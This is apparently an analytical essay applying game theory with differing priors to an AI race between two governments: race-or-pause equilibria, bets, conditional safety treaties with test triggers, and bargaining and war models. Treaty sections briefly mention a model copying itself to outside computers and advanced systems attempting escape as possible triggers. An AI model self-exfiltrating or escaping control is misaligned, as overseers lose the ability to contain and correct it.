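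Equilibrium with different priors therefore needs a situation in between, where players can observe each other's conduct but not its results. Dekel and colleagues prove that in such cases the Nash equilibria are exactly the self-confirming ones, as long as players also have correct beliefs about the probability of each of their possible types. These assumptions about observation, which an economist they cite called fairly extreme, are not so extreme for AI. Satellites can show that a rival is building data centres, but until a catastrophe happens, nobody sees how close it was. Two governments could watch each other race for years and learn a lot about each other's habits without settling whether the risk of catastrophe was 1 percent or 25 percent.

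Another of their examples shows how a disagreement can survive any amount of play. One of two payoff tables is correct, and each player is certain of a different one. Each has a choice that is best under the table it believes in, whatever the other does. When they make those choices, both get zero under either table, so nothing they experience can show which of them is right.

Governments in a one-time race have less chance to learn each other's strategies than players in a repeated game. Their different priors persist because no experience corrects them, but so do their mistakes about each other. Each can watch how its rival handles smaller decisions, such as whether to delay a new model, but a government that is cautious when only a few weeks' delay is at stake might not be cautious when the lead is at stake.

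Players would also fail to learn some things in a race that lasted many rounds. In a simple case from Dekel and colleagues, a player can stay out and get zero, or go in and get either 2 or −1. A player who thinks the bad result has more than a two-thirds chance stays out forever and never learns whether that belief was wrong. Similarly, a government that races every year never sees how its rival would have responded to a pause. *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* shows more generally that, under certain conditions, beliefs in infinitely repeated games approach either Nash equilibria or "subjective" equilibria, which need not be Nash.

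Dekel and colleagues accept that players might reach equilibrium by reasoning instead of learning, in which case different priors would be less of a problem. They doubt that this could work when a game has several equilibria, which is the case in only part of the race-or-pause game. If A knows that B is at 1 percent, it can work out that B will race. If both are at 25 percent, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both equilibria, and A cannot work out from the payoffs which one B has in mind.

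### When each government waits for the other

A government that puts the danger at 25 percent pauses only if it thinks there is at least a 26 percent chance that its rival will pause. Suppose both governments put the danger at 25 percent, but each thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other puts it at 1 percent and is sure to race. Each then sees at most a 20 percent chance that its rival will pause, so both race, even though both would have preferred a mutual pause and neither underestimated the danger.

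Exchanging estimates might not solve this. A may know that B is at 25 percent but think it 80 percent likely that B still believes A is at 1 percent. A then expects B to race, and races too. The same thing can happen at every higher level of belief.

Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, found a class of games in which one number sums up all these levels. In their simplest model, two players decide whether to invest in a project. Not investing gives zero. Investing gives θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. Each player sees θ with a small error, and their priors about the errors may differ. Let q be the probability a player gives to the other having seen a higher value than it did. A player who sees the value x invests if

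$$x + q > 1$$

and stays out if the sum is below 1. Under a common prior, the symmetry of the model forces q to be 1/2. With different priors, q can be anything from 0 to 1, and a higher q makes up for a lower value of the project one for one.

A player at the cutoff expects the other to invest only if the other has seen something better, which has probability q. Izmalkov and Yildiz reach the result by repeatedly eliminating choices that could not be best, so it does not depend on players knowing each other's strategies, and the learning objection does not apply.

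The same reasoning applies to the race-or-pause game, with pausing in place of investing. Suppose both governments study the same danger and get almost the same estimate. Then q is the probability a government assigns to its rival being the more alarmed of the two.

| Chance that the rival is more alarmed | The government pauses if its own estimate is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 50%, as under a common prior | 19% |
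| 80% | 14% |

With a common prior, two governments at 25 percent would both pause, but if each thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the other was more alarmed, both would race.

The difference between the governments' estimates can be tiny. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B's estimate is 0.1 points below its own and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.4 points above. On average, A expects B's estimate to equal its own. Yet if B has the same view of A, they race at 25 percent. An observer who asked only whether each government thought the other was biased would miss the problem, which depends on how likely each thinks the other is to be less worried.

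In laboratory experiments that Izmalkov and Yildiz cite, people invested at much lower values than the common-prior theory predicts, as if q were well above 1/2. *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* also reports that people with very precise information came close to the outcome that was best for everyone, where the theory predicts the safer choice. Szkup and Trevino suggest that optimism about the other player could explain this. These results give some reason to hope that rivals could coordinate on a pause, but governments that have spent years describing each other as a threat probably have a much lower q than laboratory subjects, who have no reason to think each other reckless.

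### How a small doubt spreads

In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, two players try to coordinate through messages that may get lost. A variant shows how different priors can magnify a small doubt. Both governments are at 25 percent, and everyone knows this about B, but B thinks there is a 4 percent chance that A is at 1 percent. If A is at 25 percent, its computer sends a confirmation. B's computer acknowledges it, A's acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. Each government thinks that 4 percent of its own messages get lost but only 1 percent of the other's.

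If B receives nothing, either A is at 1 percent or A's message got lost. B assigns a probability of about 81 percent to the first explanation. A government at 25 percent races if it is more than 74 percent sure that its rival will, so B races.

If A sends its confirmation and gets no reply, either its message got lost or B's reply did. A thinks there is an 81 percent chance that its own message got lost, in which case B received nothing and is racing. So A races too. If B gets A's confirmation but hears nothing after its own reply, it reasons the same way about that reply. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both governments race no matter how many messages arrive. They would still race if all the percentages were a hundred times smaller.

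If they instead agreed that 1 percent of messages in each direction got lost, a government that received no reply would think its own message and the reply were about equally likely to have been lost. It would therefore be only about 50 percent sure that its rival was racing because of a lost message. The doubt would stop spreading, and both could pause once A's first confirmation had arrived.

*On the strategic impact of an event under non-common priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2012) shows in general that an event with a small probability, such as A being at 1 percent, has a limited effect on behaviour across the whole game if priors are common. Without a common prior, the effect can be arbitrarily large. But the limit on the effect rises with the distance between the priors, so it is lower when they are close. In the message example, the doubt stops spreading when each government thinks its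 own messages are less than about three times as likely to get lost as its rival's.

In *Robust equilibria under non-common priors*, Oyama and Tercieux call an equilibrium robust if similar behaviour remains possible in every nearby game where each player is nearly certain that the payoffs are as described, that the others know this, and so on up to a very high level. For almost all games, when players may have different priors, an equilibrium is robust exactly when it is the only rationalizable outcome.

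Eight of the nine cells in the table of race-or-pause outcomes pass that test. The exception is the middle cell, where both estimates lie between 12.5 and 38.5 percent. There, it is rationalizable for one government to pause while the other races, if A expects B to pause and B expects A to race. Under a common prior, a mutual pause at an estimate of 25 percent would survive small doubts, because each government needs little confidence in the other.

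### What an analyst can still predict

An analyst who estimates that B is at 1 percent can predict that it will race without knowing what it believes about A. The forecast would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. If B were at 12 percent, the forecast would be much less reliable, because a small error in the estimate or the assumed payoffs could mean that B is actually in the range where it copies its rival. For a real government, the analyst would also have to know how much it values the lead and fears a catastrophe.

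A's response is harder to predict. Suppose A's estimate is 25 percent, and A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's estimate is 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 25 percent and B will pause. A then expects −1.56 from pausing and −1.75 from racing, so it pauses. If B's estimate is in fact 1 percent, B races alone, but A would have raced too if it had known that estimate.

The analyst doesn't have to decide whether B has an unusual prior or misreads its information. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos showed that errors in processing information and differences in priors are interchangeable as explanations of players' decisions. Advisers who disagree about whether B is irrational can therefore still agree about what it will do.

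If both governments are in the middle range, the analyst can say how much trust a pause would require, but not whether it will happen. At 13 percent, each government would have to be almost certain that the other would pause. At 30 percent, it would need to be only 14 percent sure, so a pause seems much more plausible, though the robustness theorem still doesn't guarantee it. If a new test moved both governments from 25 percent to 20 or 30 percent, a race and a pause would both still be possible. The analyst would learn more by finding out what each government's advisers privately expect the other side to do.

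## Can rivals who disagree about the risk bet on it or sign a conditional treaty?

Two governments can both expect to gain by betting on the danger of AI if they have different priors. If they share a prior and differ only in what they have observed, each should be suspicious of any bet the other wants to make. This matters for diplomacy because a treaty that takes effect only if a model fails an agreed test works much like a bet.

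### A game nobody should play

A dice game from Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) shows how private information can prevent a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number gets 1, the other loses 1, and a tie is worth nothing. Each also pays a cost of less than 1/6 for playing. If either refuses, both get zero.

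If Alice considers only her own die, she will play with a 4, 5 or 6. A 4 beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the cost. With a 3, she expects to lose 1/6. The same is true for Bob.

But the game takes place only if Bob agrees to it. He would refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees he has at least a 4, and Alice can at best tie with her own 4. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should Bob. A player who agrees must then have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and both should refuse with a 5 as well. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and pay the cost for nothing, so they refuse too. Nobody plays, even though a player who rolls a 6 starts out with a five-in-six chance of having the higher number.

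Two governments with secret test results are in a similar position. If A has seen alarming results and B reassuring ones, each may at first like the odds of a bet on whether the next model is safe. Each should then ask what the other must have seen to want the other side of the bet.

### Private information gives no reason to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Their traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral and have already made every trade that would benefit them all. They also agree on how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, which Milgrom and Stokey call having "concordant" beliefs. Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody expects to gain from it, and strictly risk-averse traders make no trade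 at all.

The theorem does not require the traders to have the same prior about the danger. It would still apply if government A started at 20 percent and government B at 1 percent, as long as they agreed on the likelihoods, because it assumes they have already made every bet that this difference justified. Real governments have made no such bets about AI, so the theorem does not rule out gains from a first bet.

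Public evidence can create new reasons to trade if the governments disagree about what it means. Milgrom and Stokey show that a public announcement leads to no further trade exactly when everyone agrees on the likelihood ratios. In an earlier example, an incident multiplied A's odds of danger by 4 and B's by two thirds. Governments like these could find a new bet after every incident, and a treaty that suited both one year might need renegotiating the next.

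How far the governments reason also matters. In an example from Milgrom and Stokey, adapted here to AI, government A wins 1 from government B if a model fails a test and loses 1 to B if it passes. There are five possible situations, and both governments know the probabilities below.

| Situation | Model fails | Model passes | A's group | B's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | {1} |
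| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {2, 3} |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | {4, 5} |

In situation 3, A puts the chance of a failure at 2/3, and B puts the chance of a pass at 2/3, so both accept the bet based on their own information. A seems to learn nothing from B's acceptance, because B's own information would also lead it to accept in situation 4. B can reason the same way about A, so both still accept.

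The bet fails only if they take this reasoning further. In situation 1, B would expect a failure and refuse. So if A's group were {1, 2}, B would accept only in situation 2, where A would probably lose. A should therefore refuse throughout that group. By the same reasoning, B should refuse throughout {4, 5}. That leaves only situation 3, where a failure and a pass are equally likely, so even a slightly risk-averse government refuses.

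Negotiating can spare the parties some of this reasoning. In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) modelled two people discussing a possible bet. If the two share priors and their information partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether to accept the bet reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable.

### Betting as a test for different priors

The theorem also has a converse. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994) and independent work by the economist Yossi Feinberg give conditions under which people whose beliefs don't fit a common prior can always find a bet. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) gives a short proof that, in a finite model, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

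The example adapted from Gul, in which B's estimate depended on nothing A knew, allows such a bet. A always expected the score to be 11, and B always expected it to be 12. If B pays A 11.5 and A pays B the score, each expects to gain 0.5 whatever its private information, and this is common knowledge.

Samet proves that some score like this exists whenever there is no common prior. The priors that fit A's beliefs form one set, and the priors that fit B's beliefs form another. Each set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its priors. A common prior would belong to both sets. If they don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, and this surface defines a quantity that one government always expects to be higher than the other does. The two governments can trade it at a price between their expectations.

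The size of the available gain indicates how far apart the beliefs are. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, proved that if beliefs are close to having a common prior, no bet can give everyone an expected gain of more than a small fraction of the stakes. Suppose A puts the chance that a model fails a test at 60 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. If B pays A 100 after a failure and A pays B 48 after a pass, each expects to gain about 41. If A instead put the chance at 6 percent, the best such bet with a maximum payment of 100 would give each an expected gain of about 0.5.

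The equivalence can fail in models with infinitely many states. Feinberg found one with no common prior and no such bet, and *Charges and Bets* restores the equivalence by allowing a broader kind of prior. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025), Hellman and Pintér argue that a single shared distribution is not always a meaningful way to describe consistent beliefs in such models. A treaty about whether an AI model passes a test can be analyzed with finitely many states, so this is a minor problem for governments.

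A bigger problem is that betting tests the players' present beliefs, which may fit a common prior even if the players started with different ones. Suppose Alice thinks her own die is fair and Bob's is loaded to land low, while Bob thinks his is fair and Alice's is loaded to land low. Before they roll, they can bet on Alice's number. Once each has seen only their own roll, their beliefs about each other's roll fit a common prior in which both dice are loaded, so no bet appeals to both of them.

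Governments with different priors might refuse to bet for other reasons. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, showed that if both sides have private information that varies smoothly enough, there is a range of odds at which neither will bet either way, because each takes the other's willingness to bet as evidence against its own side of the bet. A government might also work with a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favorable probability in that range. If A's range is 5 to 30 percent and B's is 1 to 20 percent, no odds suit both.

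An accepted bet also does not prove that priors differ. A government whose exports would collapse if its models failed might bet on failure as insurance. Or both governments might stop reasoning too early, as in situation 3.

If rivals bet because their priors differ, the direction of the bet may show how they differ. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* studies zero-sum trade with a rich choice of contracts and finds that the direction of trade follows the traders' disagreement, not their private information. On that account, A buying protection from B would suggest that A had the more pessimistic prior, whatever secret tests the two had run. The result may not carry over to a treaty, which isn't zero-sum.

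### Why asking about beliefs is not enough

Diplomats could try to find out whether two governments' priors differ by asking each government what it believes, what it thinks the other believes, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of such questions can show this in a finite model if the priors have the same support, meaning that neither government gives zero probability to a state that the other considers possible. However many levels of belief the diplomats ask about, the answers will also fit some model with a common prior.

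A small version of Lipman's construction has eight equally likely states. AI is dangerous in D1 to D4 and safe in S1 to S4.

| Government | Groups of states it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| A | {D1, D2, S1}, {D3, D4, S2}, {S3, S4} |
| B | {D1, S1, S2}, {D2, S3, S4}, {D3, D4} |

The true state is D1. A puts the probability that AI is dangerous at 2/3, B puts it at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They share a prior, but they look like two governments with different priors. The difference shows only at the next level of beliefs. A cannot rule out D2, where B would consider S3 possible, and in S3 A would be certain that AI was safe. Adding more states moves this discrepancy to a higher level, and Lipman's general model uses 2<sup>N</sup> copies of each original state to match beliefs up to level N.

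An even-odds bet on danger could distinguish different priors from private information, which the questions cannot do. If the governments' priors were 2/3 and 1/3, with no private information, both would accept. In the eight-state model, A would refuse in {S3, S4} because it would be sure to lose. B would then refuse in {D2, S3, S4}, since A would accept only in D2, where B loses. In D1, A can therefore expect B to accept only if the state is D1 or S1, which are equally likely. B reaches the same conclusion about A, so each would expect to break even, and any small cost makes both refuse.

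With more states, though, this unravelling takes more steps, and officials would eventually fail to follow it. They would then accept the bet even if they shared a common prior. So although betting is a good test of priors for perfect reasoners, a government's acceptance of a bet is only evidence that its prior differs from its rival's.

### A treaty that works like a bet

Suppose A and B agree on a red-line test, which checks for something neither will tolerate, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. A thinks B's next model has a 60 percent chance of failing, and B thinks the chance is 5 percent. A one-year cap on B's training runs would lower B's payoff by 10. It would raise A's payoff by 10 if the model would fail the test, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

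| Terms | Expected value to A | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts the cap now | 6 | 10 |
| B accepts the cap only if its model fails | 6 | 0.5 |

No transfer would make the first treaty attractive to both sides. For the second, any transfer from A to B worth between 0.5 and 6 would. If A offers a trade concession that both sides value at 3, A expects to gain 3 overall and B expects to gain 2.5. The whole gain comes from their disagreement. If both put the chance of failure at 60 percent, A would gain 6 from the conditional cap and B would lose 6, so no transfer could leave both better off.

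B must also be willing to comply if its model fails. In the race-or-pause game, a government that puts the risk at 1 percent would break any mutual pause, but one that puts it at 15 percent would keep to the pause if its rival did. Suppose both governments promise to pause after a failure, and a failure would raise B's estimate from 1 percent to 15. B would then want to keep its promise as long as its rival did. B can consistently hold a 1 percent estimate now while expecting a 5 percent chance that it will rise to 15, because that possibility contributes only 0.75 percentage points to the current estimate.

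A trigger is much less useful if B would explain the failure away. B would still see little downside to signing the treaty, since it expects to pass, but after a failure it would see no reason to accept a loss of 10. The two governments should therefore look for a result that B considers unlikely and agrees in advance would be alarming.

### Proposals for triggers

The closest published proposal to such a treaty is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). It would require audits of models that need more than a set amount of computation to train. As part of these audits, AI safety institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control or misuse, member states would have to make sure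 that development paused.

The first trigger is the size of the training run. Proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The second is the institutes' finding, and this is the trigger A and B could in effect bet on. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

A treaty can also begin with a limit and make its removal conditional. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines what should allow countries to relax a cap on training computation. Such a condition could exploit disagreement as well. Suppose a cap costs B 2 a year, is worth 2 a year to A, and ends once B passes an annual test. If B expects to pass 95 percent of the time, it expects the cap to last about 1.05 years and cost 2.1. If A puts the chance at 40 percent each year, it expects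 2.5 years of protection, worth 5. (This assumes that the results in different years are independent.)

Rather than fixing the test at the start, Finke recommends a five-year cap during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end. Waiting avoids writing a bad test in a hurry, but B cannot judge the value of a condition that nobody has written. A sceptical government and a worried one might also both sign, each believing that the organisation will come round to its own view.

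No government appears to have adopted a treaty with a trigger of this kind. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as "still in very early stages". Some existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, do use thresholds. The Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk, but that threshold depends on the size of the training run, not on test results. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing might one day supply triggers, if the two governments agree on which incidents count.

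### Choosing what to bet on

A direct bet on catastrophe would fail because A would win only when B could no longer pay. Instead, B could give A 100 now, and A could repay 110 after an agreed period if there has been no catastrophe. Suppose A puts the risk over that period at 20 percent and B puts it at 1 percent. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain, because A expects to repay 88 and B expects to receive about 109. But the deal would not slow any training run, and B would have to trust A to repay.

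A treaty therefore needs a trigger that comes before the catastrophe, and the governments must disagree about how likely that trigger is. In an earlier example, they both put the chance that advanced systems would try to escape at 50 percent and disagreed only about whether anyone could contain them. If an escape attempt triggered the cap, B's expected loss would be 5 rather than 0.5, so the disagreement about catastrophe would no longer keep that loss small.

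The trigger also has to be hard to manipulate. If B privately learned that its model had a 60 percent chance of failing, it could gain up to 6 by hiding the flaw. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a condition for relaxing limits, regardless of its intent. If the condition is an absence of AI incidents, someone who wants the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. A treaty that paused B's development after an incident would similarly tempt A to cause one.

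The best-known tests are also weak evidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording prompts can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's AI safety institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if a test finds no dangerous capability, but not necessarily dangerous if the test finds one. A model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. B could use that argument to dispute almost any failed test. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

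Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If the treaty required this, an inconclusive test would stop B's model, and B would have to raise its 5 percent estimate of the chance of triggering the cap. A would get more protection but would have to offer B more in return.

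### Keeping the bargain

Older treaties provide little precedent for objective triggers. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Many instead let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. A failed AI test could lead to a similar dispute, especially if each government relied on its own experts to interpret the result.

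A right to leave also limits the treaty's value. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This protects members if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. But if B could use the clause to escape a one-year cap after four months, the cap would give A only a third of the protection, and its expected value would fall from 6 to 2.

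B might also cheat while staying in the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues think computation is the easiest thing to monitor. Chip makers could report sales, cloud companies could report large training runs, and satellites could look for data centres. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tracking devices built into the chips would help, but engineers don't yet know how well they would work.

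Checking the test may be harder than counting chips. A safety institute may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if the model was developed in its own country, so A would have to accept results from B's institute for B's models. Scholefield and colleagues reported in 2025 that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Joint tests with methods fixed in advance would require less trust than accepting each other's results, but they would expose more of each side's technology.

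### When eagerness gives away a secret

The reasoning from the dice game applies again when one side may already know the test's result. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B has secretly run the red-line test, and that a secret run would perfectly predict the official result. B will sign unless it knows that its model will fail. If B signs, A lowers its estimate of the chance of failure from 60 percent to about 43 percent, and the treaty's expected value to A falls from 6 to 4.3. That is still well above the 0.5 that an untested B would need, so a deal remains possible.

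With a common prior, the same suspicion would prevent a deal. If both governments started at 30 percent, an untested B would want at least 3 for signing. B's signature would lower A's estimate to about 18 percent, so the treaty would be worth only 1.8 to A.

The two governments could avoid most of this problem by signing before either can run the test, ideally before B has trained the model. Neither would then have a secret result to exploit, and each could treat the other's willingness to sign as evidence of its prior. But they would have to describe the test without knowing exactly what the model will be like, which leaves more room for a dispute when the result comes in.

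## Does open disagreement delay agreement or lead to conflict?

Open disagreement can stop two powers from settling a dispute if each expects to win a conflict, or if each expects the other to change its mind soon. A disagreement about the risk of a shared catastrophe is less of an obstacle to a deal, because the more worried side has a strong reason to settle. That disagreement still affects which side gets the better terms and whether both sides would keep to them.

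### Why rational powers might fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, two states that could foresee its result would both do better by agreeing on that result without fighting. In Fearon's example, two states divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

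Now suppose each state is certain that it would win. Each values war at $80, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be each state's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be their costs of fighting as a share of the prize. A deal is possible only if

$$p_A + p_B - 1 \le c_A + c_B$$

The left side measures how far their expectations conflict. Some disagreement is harmless, because both states would pay to avoid a war.

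Fearon considers three reasons why two states might both expect to win. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complex, or a state may have secret information. Fearon accepts only secret information as a fully rational explanation. Following the Harsanyi doctrine, he attributes different readings of the same facts to bounded rationality, a limited ability to work through hard problems.

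Secret information alone does not explain war, because both sides could gain by sharing it. Fearon adds that states have reasons to hide or distort what they know. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced the improvement.

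Fearon's other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one would later break it. He also allows that disputes over things states cannot divide could cause war, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually pay each other or link several issues.

Fearon's treatment of complexity is less convincing for AI. He argues that rational states should know that there is only one true probability of victory, and therefore that some deal must be better for both than war. But they could know that such a deal exists without knowing which deal it is. If each trusts its own estimate, each will think that the other should give way. Calling this "bounded rationality" doesn't explain how two governments could correct their estimates of a danger that has no track record.

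The commitment problem fits an AI race better. In the race-or-pause game, where government A puts the risk at 25 percent and government B puts it at 1 percent, both would prefer an enforceable mutual pause to a mutual race. Without enforcement, B would break the pause, because its low estimate of the risk makes cheating attractive.

Optimism about winning shrinks the bargaining range, but fear of catastrophe widens it, even if only one side is afraid. In the $100 example, suppose both governments are certain they would win a race, but A also sees a 25 percent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize and cost A another $300. Racing is now worth −$20 to A and still $80 to B. They can agree, but B will demand at least $80.

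A worried government might also consider using force. Suppose A could end the race by sabotaging B's data centres, and each side would lose 1.5 in the resulting conflict. A would prefer this to continuing the race, in which it expects to lose 2.25. If B knew A's estimate, it would expect the attack and pause instead, as long as A paused too, even if B did not share A's fear of the race.

A fight is more likely if B thinks A is exaggerating. In July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon argues that such warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. Two AI powers would be safer in this respect if they openly disagreed than if each doubted that the other meant what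 it said.

### War as a way of learning

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, let two states have different priors about which of them would win a war fought to a decisive end. The states bargain while they fight, and the war is a random walk in which each battle moves one side a step closer to victory. In an earlier version of the model, as Slantchev (2003) describes it in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, the states fight whenever they fail to agree, revise their beliefs after each battle, and settle once their expectations converge.

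Suppose, for example, that each state expects to win 80 percent of the battles, and that its belief is as firm as if it had already seen ten. Their expectations add up to 160 percent. If they then win equal numbers of battles, the total falls to 130 percent after ten battles and 110 percent after fifty. (The figures are invented, and the updating rule is a standard statistical one.)

Smith and Stam's model predicts that a later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. If the states do fight again, the longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the new one is likely to be. The example suggests that this is because the states have much less left to disagree about after fifty battles than after ten.

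Fey and Ramsay (2006) objected in the same journal that Smith and Stam had no need to drop the common prior, using the examples adapted earlier to an accident at an AI laboratory. In their 2005 draft, they also argued that explaining war by different priors is like saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". They preferred a common prior because it forces a theorist to explain both where a disagreement came from and how it ended. They treated education, culture and life experience as information, and asked what else different priors could represent.

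Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that different priors are a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle their disagreements through war.

Fey and Ramsay are right that a theorist can explain almost any war by giving the two sides suitable priors. A convincing explanation would need evidence of those priors from before the war. But Fey and Ramsay go too far when they compare differing priors to a taste for fighting. A state that enjoyed fighting would have no reason to stop when it learned that it was weaker than it had thought. The states in Smith and Stam's model do stop, and they are less likely to fight again. The race-or-pause game showed the same difference, since B and its twin with other values behaved alike only until new evidence arrived.

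A country's generals have a different prior, rather than better information, if their schooling made them overconfident without teaching them anything about the enemy's army.

Evidence that wars end as beliefs converge would not show that the beliefs started from different priors. In Slantchev's model, the opponents share a prior and one of them has secret information about their relative strength. They also settle once they have learned enough, from each other's offers as well as from battles. Slantchev called the players in Smith and Stam's earlier version "nonrational". If he meant only that their priors differed, the label was too harsh, because Savage's axioms allow different priors.

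The two powers would probably learn less from an AI race than from a war. Each new model shows who is ahead, so racing can correct a mistaken belief about who would win. But the powers may still disagree as much as before about how likely a catastrophe is, because shared evidence doesn't always bring estimates together.

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem, which generalised the logic of their dice game, ruled out war caused only by optimism on both sides. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the theorem's models let either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the standard model they defend, one state makes an offer and the other can accept it or go to war, and war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

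Fey and Ramsay later added bargaining in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016) and concluded that mutual optimism was at best a partial explanation of war. Slantchev and Tarar's objection applies directly to AI, because a government can cancel a bet by refusing it but can't stop its rival from racing by staying out of the race.

### Why lasting optimism can bring quick agreement

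Economists have often blamed optimism for delays in wage negotiations and lawsuits. Yildiz showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) that this explanation depends on how long the optimism will last.

In his first example, two players bargain over a dollar that will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each player is certain that it will make tomorrow's offer, and because that offer is the last, whoever makes it can keep everything. Each therefore wants at least 70 cents today, and they fail to agree.

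Yildiz then extended the game to four days. The dollar still loses 30 percent of its value each day, and each player is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers. The result follows by working backwards:

1. On day 3, they cannot agree, because each expects to take everything on day 4.
2. On day 2, they know that without a deal they would have to wait until day 4, by which time the prize would have lost about half its value. Each would accept 49 percent of the prize now. Whoever makes the offer can therefore keep 51 percent.
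3. On day 1, each expects to get that 51 percent tomorrow, which is worth about 36 cents today. The two claims add up to 72 cents, so they agree at once.

The players are just as optimistic as in the two-day game. But each knows that the other will still be stubborn tomorrow, so neither can expect to gain much by waiting.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let $S_t$ be the total that the two players expect at the start of round t, as a fraction of the prize, and let δ be the fraction of its value that the prize keeps from one round to the next. They can agree in round t if $\delta S_{t+1}$ is at most 1. Let $y_t$ be the amount by which their estimates of their own chances of making the offer in round t add up to more than 1. If they agree in round t, then

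$$S_t = 1 + y_t(1 - \delta S_{t+1})$$

The term in brackets is the advantage of making the offer. If the players will be optimistic enough later for $S_{t+1}$ to be at least 1, this advantage is at most 1 − δ. Since $y_t$ lies between 0 and 1, $S_t$ is between 1 and 2 − δ. Because 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ, they can also agree in round t − 1 and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. Yildiz proved that if optimism lasts long enough and the players don't expect to revise their beliefs, they agree immediately.

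In talks on an AI treaty, the side with the leading laboratories might have the most influence over the terms. Suppose both governments expect to lead every year from next year on, and each knows that the other will never stop expecting to lead. Yildiz's theorem implies that they would settle now.

However, the theorem assumes that both sides will carry out the deal and that their optimism is about their shares of a future agreement. Yildiz notes that the players may never agree if each is sure it will have an alternative to agreement worth well over half the prize. Two governments that each expect to win the race outright would be in this position. Yildiz also reports that, in Ali (2006), even lasting optimism can cause delay when more than two parties negotiate, though the delay is much shorter than when optimism fades.

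### Waiting for the other side to learn

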